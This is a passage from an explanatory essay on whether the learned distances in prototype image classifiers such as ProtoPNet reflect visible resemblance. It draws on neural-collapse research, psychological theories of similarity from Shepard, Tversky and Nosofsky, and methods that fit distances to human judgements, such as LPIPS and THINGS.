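| Horse in a field | Same | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 3.26 |
| Aeroplane in the sky | Different | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Truck in a field | Different | 4.12 | 1.02 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Before collapse, the bird's nearest neighbour is the aeroplane, which shares its background and general shape. After collapse, it is the horse, which has by far the highest score even though the photographs are the same. The high score now indicates a shared class rather than resemblance. The aeroplane and the truck are also now almost equally distant from the bird, so the distance no longer reflects which of them looks more like it.

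Rescaling alone cannot produce this effect, because it shrinks all distances by the same factor and leaves the nearest neighbour unchanged. For the same reason, dividing by the overall spread would not repair the match. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a common measure of collapse that is already a ratio of this kind. It divides the average squared distance of images from their class average by the average squared distance of the class averages from the overall average. In the example, this ratio falls from 16 to 0.04.

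Papyan and colleagues also found that class averages tend to become equally spaced. In the limit, one sparrow species would be as far from another sparrow species as from an albatross. The distance between two images would be zero if they belonged to the same class and some constant otherwise, so it would show only whether their labels matched.

The networks also come to choose the class with the nearest average. An ordinary classifier trained for long enough therefore behaves like a prototype network with one prototype per class, though nobody designed it to compare images. This helps explain why Gautam and colleagues lost almost no accuracy when they used cluster centres from an existing encoder as prototypes. Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability as a benefit of collapse, and the decision rule does become simple to state. But a class average is close to an image because both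 carry the same label, whether or not a person would see a likeness.

### How far networks actually collapse

Full collapse is a limit, and most of the evidence that networks approach it comes from training images. Hui and colleagues also measured new images and found that the variation among them did not become negligible in any setting tested. Some networks did not fully collapse even on their training images. A prototype network usually has to explain its decision about a new photograph, so the extreme case with only two distances does not describe its usual use.

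Hui and colleagues also worked out how much full collapse would limit finer classification. Suppose a network learns to separate "animals" from "objects" in a collection with five kinds of each. If all animals land on one point and all objects on another, no classifier that uses only those points can identify the ten kinds with more than 20 per cent accuracy. In experiments, they trained networks on two broad classes and then retrained them on the original, finer ones. Networks that had collapsed more during the first stage did worse in the second.

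The variation that remains can be informative even when it is small. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five pairs. They trained a network on the five broad labels until its representations appeared to have collapsed, then recovered the original ten classes by clustering what was left. In the invented example, a second bird at (0.4, 0) would also have moved towards the class average but would still be closer to the first bird than the horse is. The order of distances within a class may therefore reflect visible likeness even when their size mostly reflects the label. That would help a network that shows the nearest of ten prototypes from one species, but recovering broad categories such as cats and dogs is a much easier test than finding the best-matching wing.

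Theory also suggests why collapse can be incomplete. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, point out that the last layers can't arbitrarily rearrange the output of earlier layers. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, split the within-class variation of a large image classifier into two parts. During training, the variation fell steadily along the directions that separate the class averages but grew along all other directions. A linear last layer can ignore those other directions, but a straight-line distance includes them, so training a prototype network to shorten its distances favors removing variation that an ordinary classifier would keep.

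Preventing a network from rescaling its latent space does not stop collapse and can make it stronger. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary training lets a network rescale its latent points and weights together without changing its predictions, and they attribute incomplete collapse to this freedom. Their new losses fix every latent point and class prototype at length 1, so that only angles matter. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their measure of variation among images of the same class was 1.05 after ordinary training and about 0.06 with the new losses. Ordinary training also left the class averages far from evenly spaced, spread over the equivalent of 57 directions instead of the 99 that even spacing would need. Measuring angles instead of straight-line distances, as Willard and colleagues do, therefore prevents a model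 from reducing distances by shrinking its latent space, but the labels still influence the distances.

Koromilas and colleagues regard the tighter classes as an improvement, and their most collapsed design raised average accuracy on eight new tasks from 67.0 to 70.7 per cent. Hui and colleagues tested something different, which was whether a network could recover distinctions that its training labels had merged. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed networks may struggle with this, so the two findings need not conflict. A claim about resemblance within a species is closer to Hui and colleagues' test, because species labels merge all the visible differences between birds of one species.

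### Collapse in prototype networks themselves

Fewer measurements exist for networks that classify by prototypes. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Meta Learning Models* (2023) examined networks that learn new classes from a handful of examples and use the average of each class's encoded examples as its prototype. Within-class variation fell during training and came closer to zero in a larger network, but never reached it. These networks classify by distance alone, with no separate last layer, so the pull towards the class average evidently does not depend on having one. However, their prototypes are averages of whole images and do not serve as explanations.

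A related failure affects the prototypes instead of the images. When several prototypes collapse to nearly the same place, the explanation repeats the same evidence. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) traces this to training the encoder and the prototypes together under one loss, which lets both settle on a shortcut. In DINOv2, an image encoder trained without class labels, 98 per cent of the prototypes for whole images had collapsed, but only 15.9 per cent of those for parts of images. Training the prototypes with a separate objective kept them diverse. ProtoPNet also trains its encoder and prototypes together, but its prototypes are for parts of images, where collapse was much less common in DINOv2.

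Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, connect the two failures in networks of the ProtoPNet type. If training moves all patches of a species towards one average, the prototypes of that species must end up there too, because training pulls them towards the patches. Jia and colleagues call this a "geometric inevitability" and prevent it by forcing the prototypes of each class to point at right angles to one another. Without this constraint, accuracy on birds fell from 88.4 to 85.2 per cent, and a score for how consistently each prototype marks the same body part fell from 76.8 to 65.0.

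These results show that the constraint helps, but they are only indirect evidence for the explanation. Neither score measures how tightly the patches of a species cluster, and keeping prototypes apart could help for other reasons. The explanation also requires much more than Papyan and colleagues found, since they studied one latent point per image. For all patches to collapse, a bird's head, its wing and the branch it sits on would have to map to the same point. The cluster cost does not require this, since it is low as long as one patch per photograph lies near a prototype.

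Chen and colleagues' published examples also count against complete collapse. The patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same feature. Their red-bellied woodpecker also scored higher on the head prototype than on the wing prototype, and the scores would have been equal if both prototypes were at the same point. A few examples can't show how much variation typically remains. Measuring that would require taking new photographs, finding the patch that best matches each prototype, and comparing the spread of those patches within a species with the distances between species.

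## What psychology says similarity is

Even if a network's distances don't shrink and its classes don't collapse, its distances may not match people's judgments of which patches look alike. To assess that mismatch, we need to know how people compare things. Psychologists often started with the same assumption as the designers of prototype networks, that each thing can be treated as a point in a space where similar things lie close together. Their experiments showed where this assumption works and where it fails.

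### Similarity as distance on a map

In the early 1960s the psychologist Roger Shepard developed a way to draw a map from judgements of similarity. The technique, called multidimensional scaling, uses how often people confuse two items, or how similar they rate them, to place the items so that more similar pairs lie closer together. Colours form a rough circle on such a map, with red near violet, although the two lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum.

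The map also predicts behaviour. If an animal has learned that one tone signals food, it will respond to other tones too, but less strongly the more they differ from the first. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report that this generalization falls off almost exactly exponentially with distance on the map. In 1987 Shepard proposed the pattern as a universal law:

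g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here g is the strength of generalization at distance d, and k sets how fast g declines with distance. With k = 1, generalization is 37 per cent of its full strength at distance 1 and 14 per cent at distance 2.

Shepard derived the curve from an assumption about what the animal doesn't know. Suppose it finds that a berry is edible. Berries within some range of sizes are presumably edible too, but the animal doesn't know the range's length or position. If the length is s and every position that includes the first berry is equally likely, the range also includes a berry differing in size by d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero when d is larger than s. The animal must average this probability over the possible lengths. If their probability density is k²s·e^(−ks), the average is exactly e^(−kd), and Shepard found that many other densities give nearly the same curve. *Generalization,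 similarity, and Bayesian inference* notes that this original formulation covers only generalization from a single stimulus to another, and only stimuli that can be represented as points in a continuous space.

Two colours lie close together on Shepard's map because people judged them to be alike. ProtoPNet's latent space was made without any such judgements, so the fact that both involve a distance is not enough reason to apply the law to a prototype network.

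### Tversky's objections

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, asked whether any distance could describe human judgements. In mathematics, a distance δ has to satisfy three conditions:

- δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0: nothing is closer to a thing than the thing itself, and this smallest distance is the same for everything.
- δ(a, b) = δ(b, a): the distance is the same in both directions.
- δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c): a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This is the triangle inequality.

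Tversky doubted the first condition because people recognise some identical pairs as identical more reliably than others. ProtoPNet gives every patch the same top score for similarity to itself.

Tversky's evidence against symmetry came from Israeli students who compared countries. He made 21 pairs, each with one country more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated the pairs on a 20-point scale, and each group saw each pair in only one order. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

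The effect on the ratings was small, with an average difference of 0.42 points in Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity*. As predicted, North Korea's similarity to China was rated higher, at about 14.2 on average, than China's similarity to North Korea, at 13.1. But some pairs went against the prediction. Japan, the more prominent country, scored 12.4 for similarity to the Philippines, and the Philippines scored 11.9 for similarity to Japan.

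Asymmetry also appears in quick perceptual judgements, so it isn't only a matter of phrasing. Tversky and a colleague flashed pairs of block letters for about a millisecond each and asked 32 people whether the two letters were the same. Some letters contain others, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the reference letter contained the letter under test, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the letter under test contained the reference letter.

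Tversky challenged the triangle inequality with an example instead of an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. Suppose someone rates these dissimilarities 2, 2 and 9. The distance from Jamaica to Russia through Cuba is then 4, less than the direct distance of 9, which violates the inequality. Tversky concedes that such numbers don't refute it, because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to each rating gives 7, 7 and 14, which satisfy the inequality.

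A latent distance has no such freedom, because its zero is fixed. Suppose one patch shares only its colour with a prototype, another shares only its shape with it, and both lie at a distance of 0.1 from it. Each scores about 4.62 by ProtoPNet's formula, ignoring ε. The two patches may have nothing visible in common, but they can be at most 0.2 apart, so they would score at least 3.26 against each other. That is far above the 1.447 that the clay-colored sparrow scored against a Brewer's sparrow.

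Tversky's experiments on context raise a more practical difficulty. One group of 35 students chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria. Another group chose among Sweden, Norway and Hungary.

| Choices offered | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Both lists included Austria, Sweden and Hungary, but one also had Poland and the other Norway. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) explains that Poland makes people think of political systems, which Austria shared with Sweden, while Norway makes them think of geography, which links Austria with Hungary. The shift for Austria was well above the average of 9 percentage points across all 20 pairs of lists.

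The same thing happened with drawings. People chose which of three schematic faces was most like a neutral one. One was smiling, one was frowning, and the third varied between groups. When the third was another smiling face, 44 per cent chose the frowning face and 42 per cent the original smiling one. When it was another frowning face, 12 per cent chose the original frowning face and 80 per cent the smiling one. Each group had 50 people, so the frowning face led by only one person in the first condition, but the shift between conditions was large.

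### Counting features instead of measuring distance

In place of a distance, Tversky proposed the contrast model. It represents each thing by a set of features, A for a and B for b, and computes the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The first term covers the features that a and b share, the second covers those that only a has, and the third covers those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights. Tversky assumed that people judging how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so α is larger than β.

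Tversky and Gati use the example of a toy train, which resembles a real train more than a real train resembles it. Suppose the two share four features, the toy has one of its own and the real train has five, all equally salient. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the two similarities are:

S(toy, real) = 4 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.2

S(real, toy) = 4 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2

The real train's extra features count heavily only when the real train is the subject of the comparison. If α and β were equal, the two results would also be equal. Tversky expected this when people judge how similar two things are "to each other".

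The model also allows one pair to be judged both more similar and more different than another. This can happen with a well-known pair if people attend more to shared features when judging similarity and more to distinctive features when judging difference. In one group of students, 67 per cent judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. In another group, 70 per cent judged the two Germanies more different. Across 20 such comparisons, the percentages choosing the better-known pair in the two tasks added up to 113.5 on average. They would add up to 100 if judgements of similarity and difference were exact opposites. Some of the sums were well below 100, so the effect is only a tendency.

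Tversky tested the model on 12 vehicles. One group of 48 people rated the similarity of every pair, and another group of 40 listed each vehicle's features. Shared and distinctive features, weighted by how many people had listed them, predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.87. When Tversky derived the weights from the similarity ratings instead, the correlation rose to 0.94. The lower correlation is the stronger evidence, because its weights came from people who had not supplied the ratings.

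The contrast model still needs a list of features. Tversky says that people first extract a limited list of relevant features from everything they know about each thing, and then compare the lists. The model describes the comparison but explains much less about how people select the relevant features.

### Distance with shifting attention

Robert Nosofsky's 1986 paper, *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship*, showed how a distance could accommodate the effects of context. In Nosofsky's model, things keep their places on the map, but attention stretches the map along the dimensions that matter for the task and compresses it along the others. With M dimensions,

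d(x, y) = c (Σ wₘ |xₘ − yₘ|ʳ)^(1/r)

s(x, y) = e^(−d(x, y))

The attention weights w₁ … w_M add up to 1, c sets the overall sensitivity, and r determines how differences on separate dimensions combine. With r = 2, the formula gives a weighted straight-line distance. With r = 1, the weighted differences add up, which suits dimensions that people can easily attend to separately, such as size and angle.

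Suppose a new bird differs from a stored bird P by 1 unit in colour and 3 in shape, and from a stored bird Q by 3 in colour and 1 in shape. Take r = 1 and c = 1.

| Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Similarity to P | Similarity to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.301 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.061 | 0.301 |

The most similar bird depends on the weights, even though the birds' positions stay the same. Nosofsky's model then classifies much as a prototype network does, by adding up similarities to the stored examples of each category and comparing the totals. If P and Q are the only stored examples of their species, a person attending mainly to colour will choose P's species with probability 0.301/(0.301 + 0.061), or about 83 per cent.

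Nosofsky, in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, built a map of 16 stimuli from the errors people made in identifying them. The same map accurately predicted how people sorted the stimuli in four categorization tasks, provided that the attention given to each dimension could change from task to task. This is good evidence that similarity can be modeled as distance despite Tversky's objection about context. But similarity then depends on the attention weights as well as on distance in the map.

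Reweighting works for neural networks too. Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki (2023), in *Deep Perceptual Similarity is Adaptable to Ambiguous Contexts*, compared images by the internal features of networks already trained on a large image collection. They created 20 definitions of similarity by randomly ranking six kinds of distortion, including rotation, blurring and a shift in hue. Under one ranking a rotated picture counted as closer to the original than a recoloured one, and under another the reverse could hold, so no single distance can satisfy both. Without retraining the networks, they learned one weight per feature for each definition, which improved agreement with the definition in 99 per cent of cases. They mention medical images, where sample preparation can change the colour without affecting the diagnosis.

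In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let an additional image set the weights. In one example, people have to pick the odd one out from pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog, leaving two vehicles. With a picture of a deer alongside, both people and the context-sensitive model picked the canoe, leaving two pictures with animals. Adding context raised the tested networks' accuracy in predicting people's choices by up to 15 per cent. Networks fitted to human judgements in this way still usually compare images symmetrically, and Born and colleagues leave asymmetry to future work.

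### What a fixed latent distance leaves out

After training, ProtoPNet's distance between two latent points depends only on those points. It is the same in both directions, so it can't reproduce the judgements about North Korea and China. It also puts pairs in a single order, so the more similar pair is always the less different one, which wasn't true of people's judgements about the two Germanies. Adding a third picture doesn't change the existing distances, whereas adding Norway changed which country people thought was most like Austria.

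Asymmetry probably matters least for explanations. A prototype network always compares the new photograph to the prototype, so the user never sees the reverse comparison. For a single photograph, distances can rank the prototypes in any order a person might. Nosofsky later argued that many asymmetries come from properties of the individual items, such as prominence, which a model can represent with a separate term alongside a symmetric distance.

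Context is a bigger problem because the matches shown in an explanation form a context for one another. A user who sees a sparrow matched with three other sparrows will probably look for fine differences in the head or wing. If an albatross replaces one of the three, the remaining sparrows may look much more alike. Similarly, Tversky found that people rated pairs of neighbouring European countries and pairs of neighbouring American countries as more similar, on average, when a list mixed the two continents than when it contained only one. ProtoPNet computes each score separately, so the scores stay the same while the user's impression changes. Whether a user agrees with a match may therefore depend partly on which other matches the designer chose to display.

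### Similar in what respect?

Nelson Goodman's essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) goes further than Tversky and questions whether overall similarity means anything. Goodman gives the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander may sort the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination and owner. Which two bags are most alike depends on who is asking and why. Medin and colleagues summarise the argument by comparing similarity to motion, which also needs a frame of reference. Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack", because the explanation comes from whatever respect one has in mind.

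Counting shared properties doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the world contains only three things, a, b and c, and belonging to any group of them counts as a property. Then a and b share exactly two properties: belonging to {a, b} and belonging to {a, b, c}. The other two pairs also share two each. With n things, every pair shares 2^(n−2) properties, so no pair is more similar than any other. To get a useful answer, we have to decide which properties matter more, and we can't learn that from counting them.

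Goodman's argument applies to fixed distances as well as learned ones. Distance between raw pixels compares images by brightness and colour at each position, and a latent distance compares them by whatever the encoder kept. Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, point out that a beer bottle is like cigarettes because both are age-restricted and like a soda because both are drinks. Training could bring either pair together, but neither result would be correct in general. Nosofsky's attention weights fit this view well because they specify numerically the respect in which things are compared.

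Medin and colleagues accept that a claim of similarity must specify the respect in which things are similar, but deny that this makes similarity useless. They argue that people choose these respects in regular ways. In one experiment they cite, people rated a raccoon and a snake as much more similar when told to think of them as pets. In another, an experimenter showed small children an object and asked for "another one". If the experimenter called the object by an invented noun, a "wug", the children chose more by shape and less by size or texture.

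According to Medin and colleagues, the comparison itself also helps set the respects in which two things are similar, because it determines which parts correspond. Suppose one person wears a striped shirt and checked trousers, and another wears a checked shirt and striped trousers. Their stripes match if one looks for patterns anywhere, but not if one compares shirt with shirt. ProtoPNet's nearest-patch rule does not require a wing to correspond to a wing.

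They also object that Goodman treats similarity as though it concerned one property at a time. Most similarity judgements combine several properties, which is why they are useful. If an unfamiliar snake resembles a rattlesnake in many ways, it is sensible to be careful even before knowing which likeness matters. A single similarity score can therefore be a good basis for a guess, but it is less satisfactory as an explanation, because a user who wants to check the guess needs to know what went into the score.

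### People's similarity changes too

Learning changes people's judgements of similarity, so even for a given respect and context they don't provide a stable standard for a network. Medin and colleagues describe how beginners sort physics problems by surface features, while experts sort them by the underlying principles. Asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically answers that both are round and fluffy, while an adult answers that both hold water and give it back.

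In *Influences of Categorization on Perceptual Discrimination* (1994), Robert Goldstone tested whether learning categories changes perception. People learned to sort simple figures, such as squares that varied in size and brightness, and then judged whether two figures were identical. They became better at detecting differences that separated the categories they had learned. Goldstone never found that they became worse at detecting differences within a category along the dimension that defined it. A collapsing network, by contrast, loses differences within a class.

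Similarity judgements can show more of the network's pattern. Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, found that members of a newly learned category came to seem more alike, but members of different categories didn't seem further apart. People may have rated objects as more alike only because they shared a category name. Goldstone, Lippa and Shiffrin (2001), in *Altering Object Representations Through Category Learning*, tested this by asking people to compare each categorized object with a neutral one that belonged to no category. If two objects have come to look more alike, their similarities to the neutral object should also become closer, which a shared name can't cause. They found evidence of both effects. Changes in how people represented the objects mostly affected members of the same category, while the names mostly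 affected comparisons between categories.

So an ornithologist and a beginner may disagree about a match without either being wrong, and a network trained on species names may agree more with the ornithologist. That agreement would be useful to ornithologists who work with the network. But it is weaker evidence of visible resemblance than it seems, because the ornithologist learned the same species categories that were used to train the network. Both may judge two patches similar because the patches come from the same species. Beginners who don't know the species names are a more independent check, although they may miss a real likeness that takes practice to see.

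### Naming the respect

In *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) apply to ProtoPNet the demand to specify in what respect two things are similar. They argue that showing a prototype isn't enough, since the user can't tell whether the network matched it by colour or by shape. Their method adds a measurement of hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture.

For each characteristic, the method makes an altered copy of the photograph. One copy has its hues shifted, for example, and another has its shapes warped. The network then scores the same patch in both versions against the prototype, and the characteristic's importance is the drop in the score:

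importance = score of the original patch − score of the altered patch

Suppose a bird's head scores 4.0 in the original image, 1.5 after the change of hue and 3.6 after the warping. The importance of each feature is the drop in score, 2.5 for hue and 0.4 for shape, so the main reason to give for the match with the prototype is hue. To describe a prototype overall, Nauta and colleagues average the importance over the training photographs, giving more weight to those that match the prototype well. They report that the results often agree with what a person can see in the prototype and help most with prototypes a viewer would otherwise misread.

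Each of these measurements is the difference between two scores. Rescaling the latent space hardly changes such differences, although it affects the scores themselves more. But the measured importance of a characteristic depends on how strongly the method alters the image, so a large change of hue and a mild warping could make hue look more important than it is. The alterations also overlap, since smoothing away texture tends to soften the edges that define a shape.

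Once an explanation names hue, a person can compare the hues of the two patches directly from their pixels, so the answer to that narrower question does not depend on the encoder or its learned distance. But Nauta and colleagues' list covers only five characteristics, and a network may rely on something else. If the network matched two patches by their compression traces, smoothing would probably remove the traces and lower the score. The explanation would then name texture, and a viewer would look at the feathers instead of the traces.

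## Fitting the distance to human judgements

If a learned distance is suspect because training fits it to species labels, researchers can fit it to people's judgements instead. They show people pictures, ask which ones look alike, and adjust the distance until it matches their answers. The evidence that two pictures are alike then comes from outside the network, and the fitted distance can also score pictures that nobody has judged.

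Fitting the distance to human judgements works well for predicting what people will say, but it is a poor way to find out whether a network's own features resemble the ones people use. A flexible fit can produce nearly the same answers from very different networks.

### Weighting features to match people's choices

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a widely used distance of this kind, introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018). To build it, the researchers cut patches of 64 by 64 pixels from photographs and made two distorted versions of each, for example one blurred and one with shifted colours. People then chose the version that looked closer to the original, making about 484,000 choices in total. The researchers kept the patches small so that people would compare visual detail rather than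 the subject of the picture.

LPIPS takes a network already trained for another task, such as classifying photographs, and compares the outputs of several of its layers:

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ Σₖ wₗₖ² (xₗₚₖ − yₗₚₖ)²

Here xₗₚₖ is the k-th number that layer l produces at position p for patch x, after the vector of numbers at each position is rescaled to length 1. Nₗ is the number of positions in layer l, and the weight wₗₖ sets how much the k-th number in that layer counts. Training keeps the network fixed and adjusts only these weights, 1,472 of them for the VGG network, until the version with the smaller distance tends to be the one people chose.

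Suppose that blurring a patch changes a number that responds to sharp edges by 0.3, while darkening it changes a different number by 0.4. Each difference is multiplied by a weight and then squared. With both weights at 1, the results are 0.09 and 0.16, so the blurred version counts as closer to the original. If people judge the darkened version to be closer, training can raise the weight on sharp edges to 2. The blurred version's distance then rises to 0.36, so the darkened version counts as closer.

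Even without fitted weights, three such networks agreed with people's choices 67.0 to 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for straight-line pixel distance and 73.9 per cent for agreement between people. On images produced by real software, such as programs that sharpen or colour photographs, fitting the weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, so most of the agreement came from the networks' original training. Zhang and colleagues also retrained a whole network on the human choices. This worked better than fitting the weights alone on the kinds of distortion used in training, but worse on the images from real software.

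*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the same collection of choices to test how closely networks match people on low-level similarity. But each choice was between two damaged copies of one image patch. A distance fitted to these choices may rank blurs and colour shifts correctly and still be a poor measure of whether one sparrow's head looks like another's.

### Fitting a transformation to people's answers

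Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, used judgements much closer than those behind LPIPS to the ones that ProtoPNet's explanations call for. People looked at photographs of 16 species of orioles, warblers, sparrows and cardinals, and chose which of several birds looked most like a given one. The unmodified output of a standard classifier predicted 67.8 per cent of these choices. An earlier method, which only reweights each output number, reached 78.0 per cent. A full linear transformation, which can also mix the numbers, did better. The best result, 90.3 per cent, came from a version in which the similarity of A to B could differ from that of B to A, as Tversky would have expected.

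The 90.3 per cent accuracy is for new questions about photographs that had already appeared in the training questions. Accuracy was lower on new photographs, which are a harder test and the relevant one for a network that has to explain its decisions about new birds.

Later work mostly uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. A collection called THINGS holds about 4.7 million such answers, from 12,340 people, about photographs of 1,854 objects. To fit a network to them, researchers multiply the encoder's output for each picture by a matrix W. The similarity of pictures a and b is then

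S(a, b) = (xₐW) · (x_bW)

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. The odd one out should be the picture left over from the most similar pair, so the predicted probability that people pick a is

P(a) = e^(S(b, c)/T) / Z

Here Z is the sum of e^(S/T) over the three possible pairs, so the three probabilities add up to 1. The temperature T controls how strongly the predictions favor one pair over the others. Fitting searches for the W that makes people's answers most probable, usually with a penalty on extreme values.

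Take an invented encoder with two outputs, one for grass and one for animals. It encodes a dog on grass as (2, 1), a cat on a sofa as (0, 1) and a football on grass as (2, 0). The dog and the football have a similarity of 4, the dog and the cat 1, and the cat and the football 0. Now let W halve the grass output and double the animal output. The dog becomes (1, 2), the cat (0, 2) and the football (1, 0), so the dog and the cat have a similarity of 4 and the dog and the football only 1. With T = 1, the predictions are:

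| Picked as the odd one out | Before fitting W | After fitting W |
|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 0.936 | 0.047 |
| Football on grass | 0.047 | 0.936 |
| Dog on grass | 0.017 | 0.017 |

If most people pick the football, the fitted distance predicts their choice well. But the encoder has not changed, and the dog is still closest to the football by the encoder's own distance.

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) fitted W to three networks trained to match images with captions. The networks' odd-one-out accuracy rose from between 46.7 and 52.8 per cent to about 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

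The simplest version of the fit badly disturbed the finer structure of the latent space. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 photographs before and after the fit, and it stayed the same for only 12.2 per cent of them. In one network, average accuracy at learning new classes from five examples fell from 67.7 to 47.6 per cent. THINGS combines three objects at random, so people's answers depend mainly on broad categories such as animals or food and contain little information about which of two sparrows looks more like a third.

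Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises W for changing which images are close neighbours. With this term, 76.3 per cent of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour and the five-example accuracy rose to 69.9 per cent, while the fit to people's answers barely worsened.

Suppose a prototype network classified by its own distance but displayed matches chosen by a fitted one. If the fit changed nearest neighbours as much as the simple version did here, nearly nine in ten pictures would appear with a different nearest match from the one under the network's own distance. If it changed them only as much as the gentler version did, about a quarter would.

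### Do better classifiers come closer to people unaided?

Fitting would be unnecessary if networks' measures of similarity moved closer to human judgements as the networks got better at their main task. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this among networks of one basic design. Those that classified better also tended to agree more with people's choices, with a correlation of 0.64.

Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, studied 26 image-classification networks released between 2012 and 2019 and found that newer, more accurate networks did not match human judgements better. They compared each layer of each network with five sets of human data, including similarity ratings for 3,000 pairs of photographs. The best overall match was a layer of GoogLeNet, a 2015 network that classifies 66.3 per cent of test photographs correctly, compared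 with nearly 80 per cent for some newer networks. The similarities computed from that layer had a correlation of 0.774 with people's ratings.

Günther and colleagues speculate that this happens because training penalizes mistaking a spotted salamander for a fire salamander as much as mistaking it for a toaster. A network may therefore give small distinguishing details as much weight as overall shape, while people judge mostly by shape. ProtoPNet's separation cost would add to this effect, since it rewards the encoder for pushing similar-looking species apart.

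Later figures show that accurate classifiers can be among the best or the worst networks at matching human similarity judgements. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested 20 networks on THINGS before any fitting. Inception-ResNet-v2, the most accurate classifier in Günther and colleagues' comparison, picked the same odd one out as people only 36.9 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The older and less accurate VGG-19 reached 46.8 per cent. But the best of the 20, at 53.7 per cent, was a large, more recent classifier with high accuracy.

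*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) also found that how well a network performed on other tasks did not predict how well people understood its features. Participants saw examples of what individual features from six networks respond to, then clicked where they expected each feature to respond in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, a standard classifier scored 86 and DINOv2, which was trained without labels, scored 71. Networks that agreed with people about broad categories had more understandable features, but agreement about fine visual detail showed no such relationship. These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only six networks, but they suggest that a network could do well on a test like LPIPS's and still have features that people find hard to interpret.

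*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) compared eight trained encoders' distances between categories with three human measures, deliberately without any fitting to human data. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.91. The table shows some of the encoders and two controls that had learned nothing.

| Encoder | THINGS (similarity) | ImageNet-HSJ (similarity) | CIFAR-10H (confusions) |
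|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on captions | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| DINOv2-small, trained on images alone | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| MAE, trained to fill in missing parts | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Raw pixels | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The figure of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on only 45 pairs of categories and an untrained network already reaches 0.53. It measures how well distances predict which of ten categories people confuse in very small photographs. On the two collections of similarity judgements, the highest correlation is 0.70. Training clearly helps there, raising the same network design from 0.11 to more than 0.5. But these are distances between whole categories, such as cats and trucks, so they don't show whether an encoder's distance between two wing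 patches would match a person's judgement of how similar they are.

### Letting the context change the distance

Vera also reanalysed experiments in which 520 adults learned an invented word from a few pictures and then chose other pictures that the word could describe. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the word to 1.1 per cent of the pictures from the wider category, such as other animals. After three varied examples, they extended it to 77.5 per cent. Yet the average distance from those pictures to the examples, measured with DINOv2-small, was almost the same in both cases, at 0.892 and 0.845. Choosing what a word covers is not quite the same as judging similarity, but here too people's answers depended heavily on what else they had seen.

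Born and colleagues, whose deer picture changed which item people saw as the odd one out, build this dependence into the formula. Their similarity between images i and j in the context of image c is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

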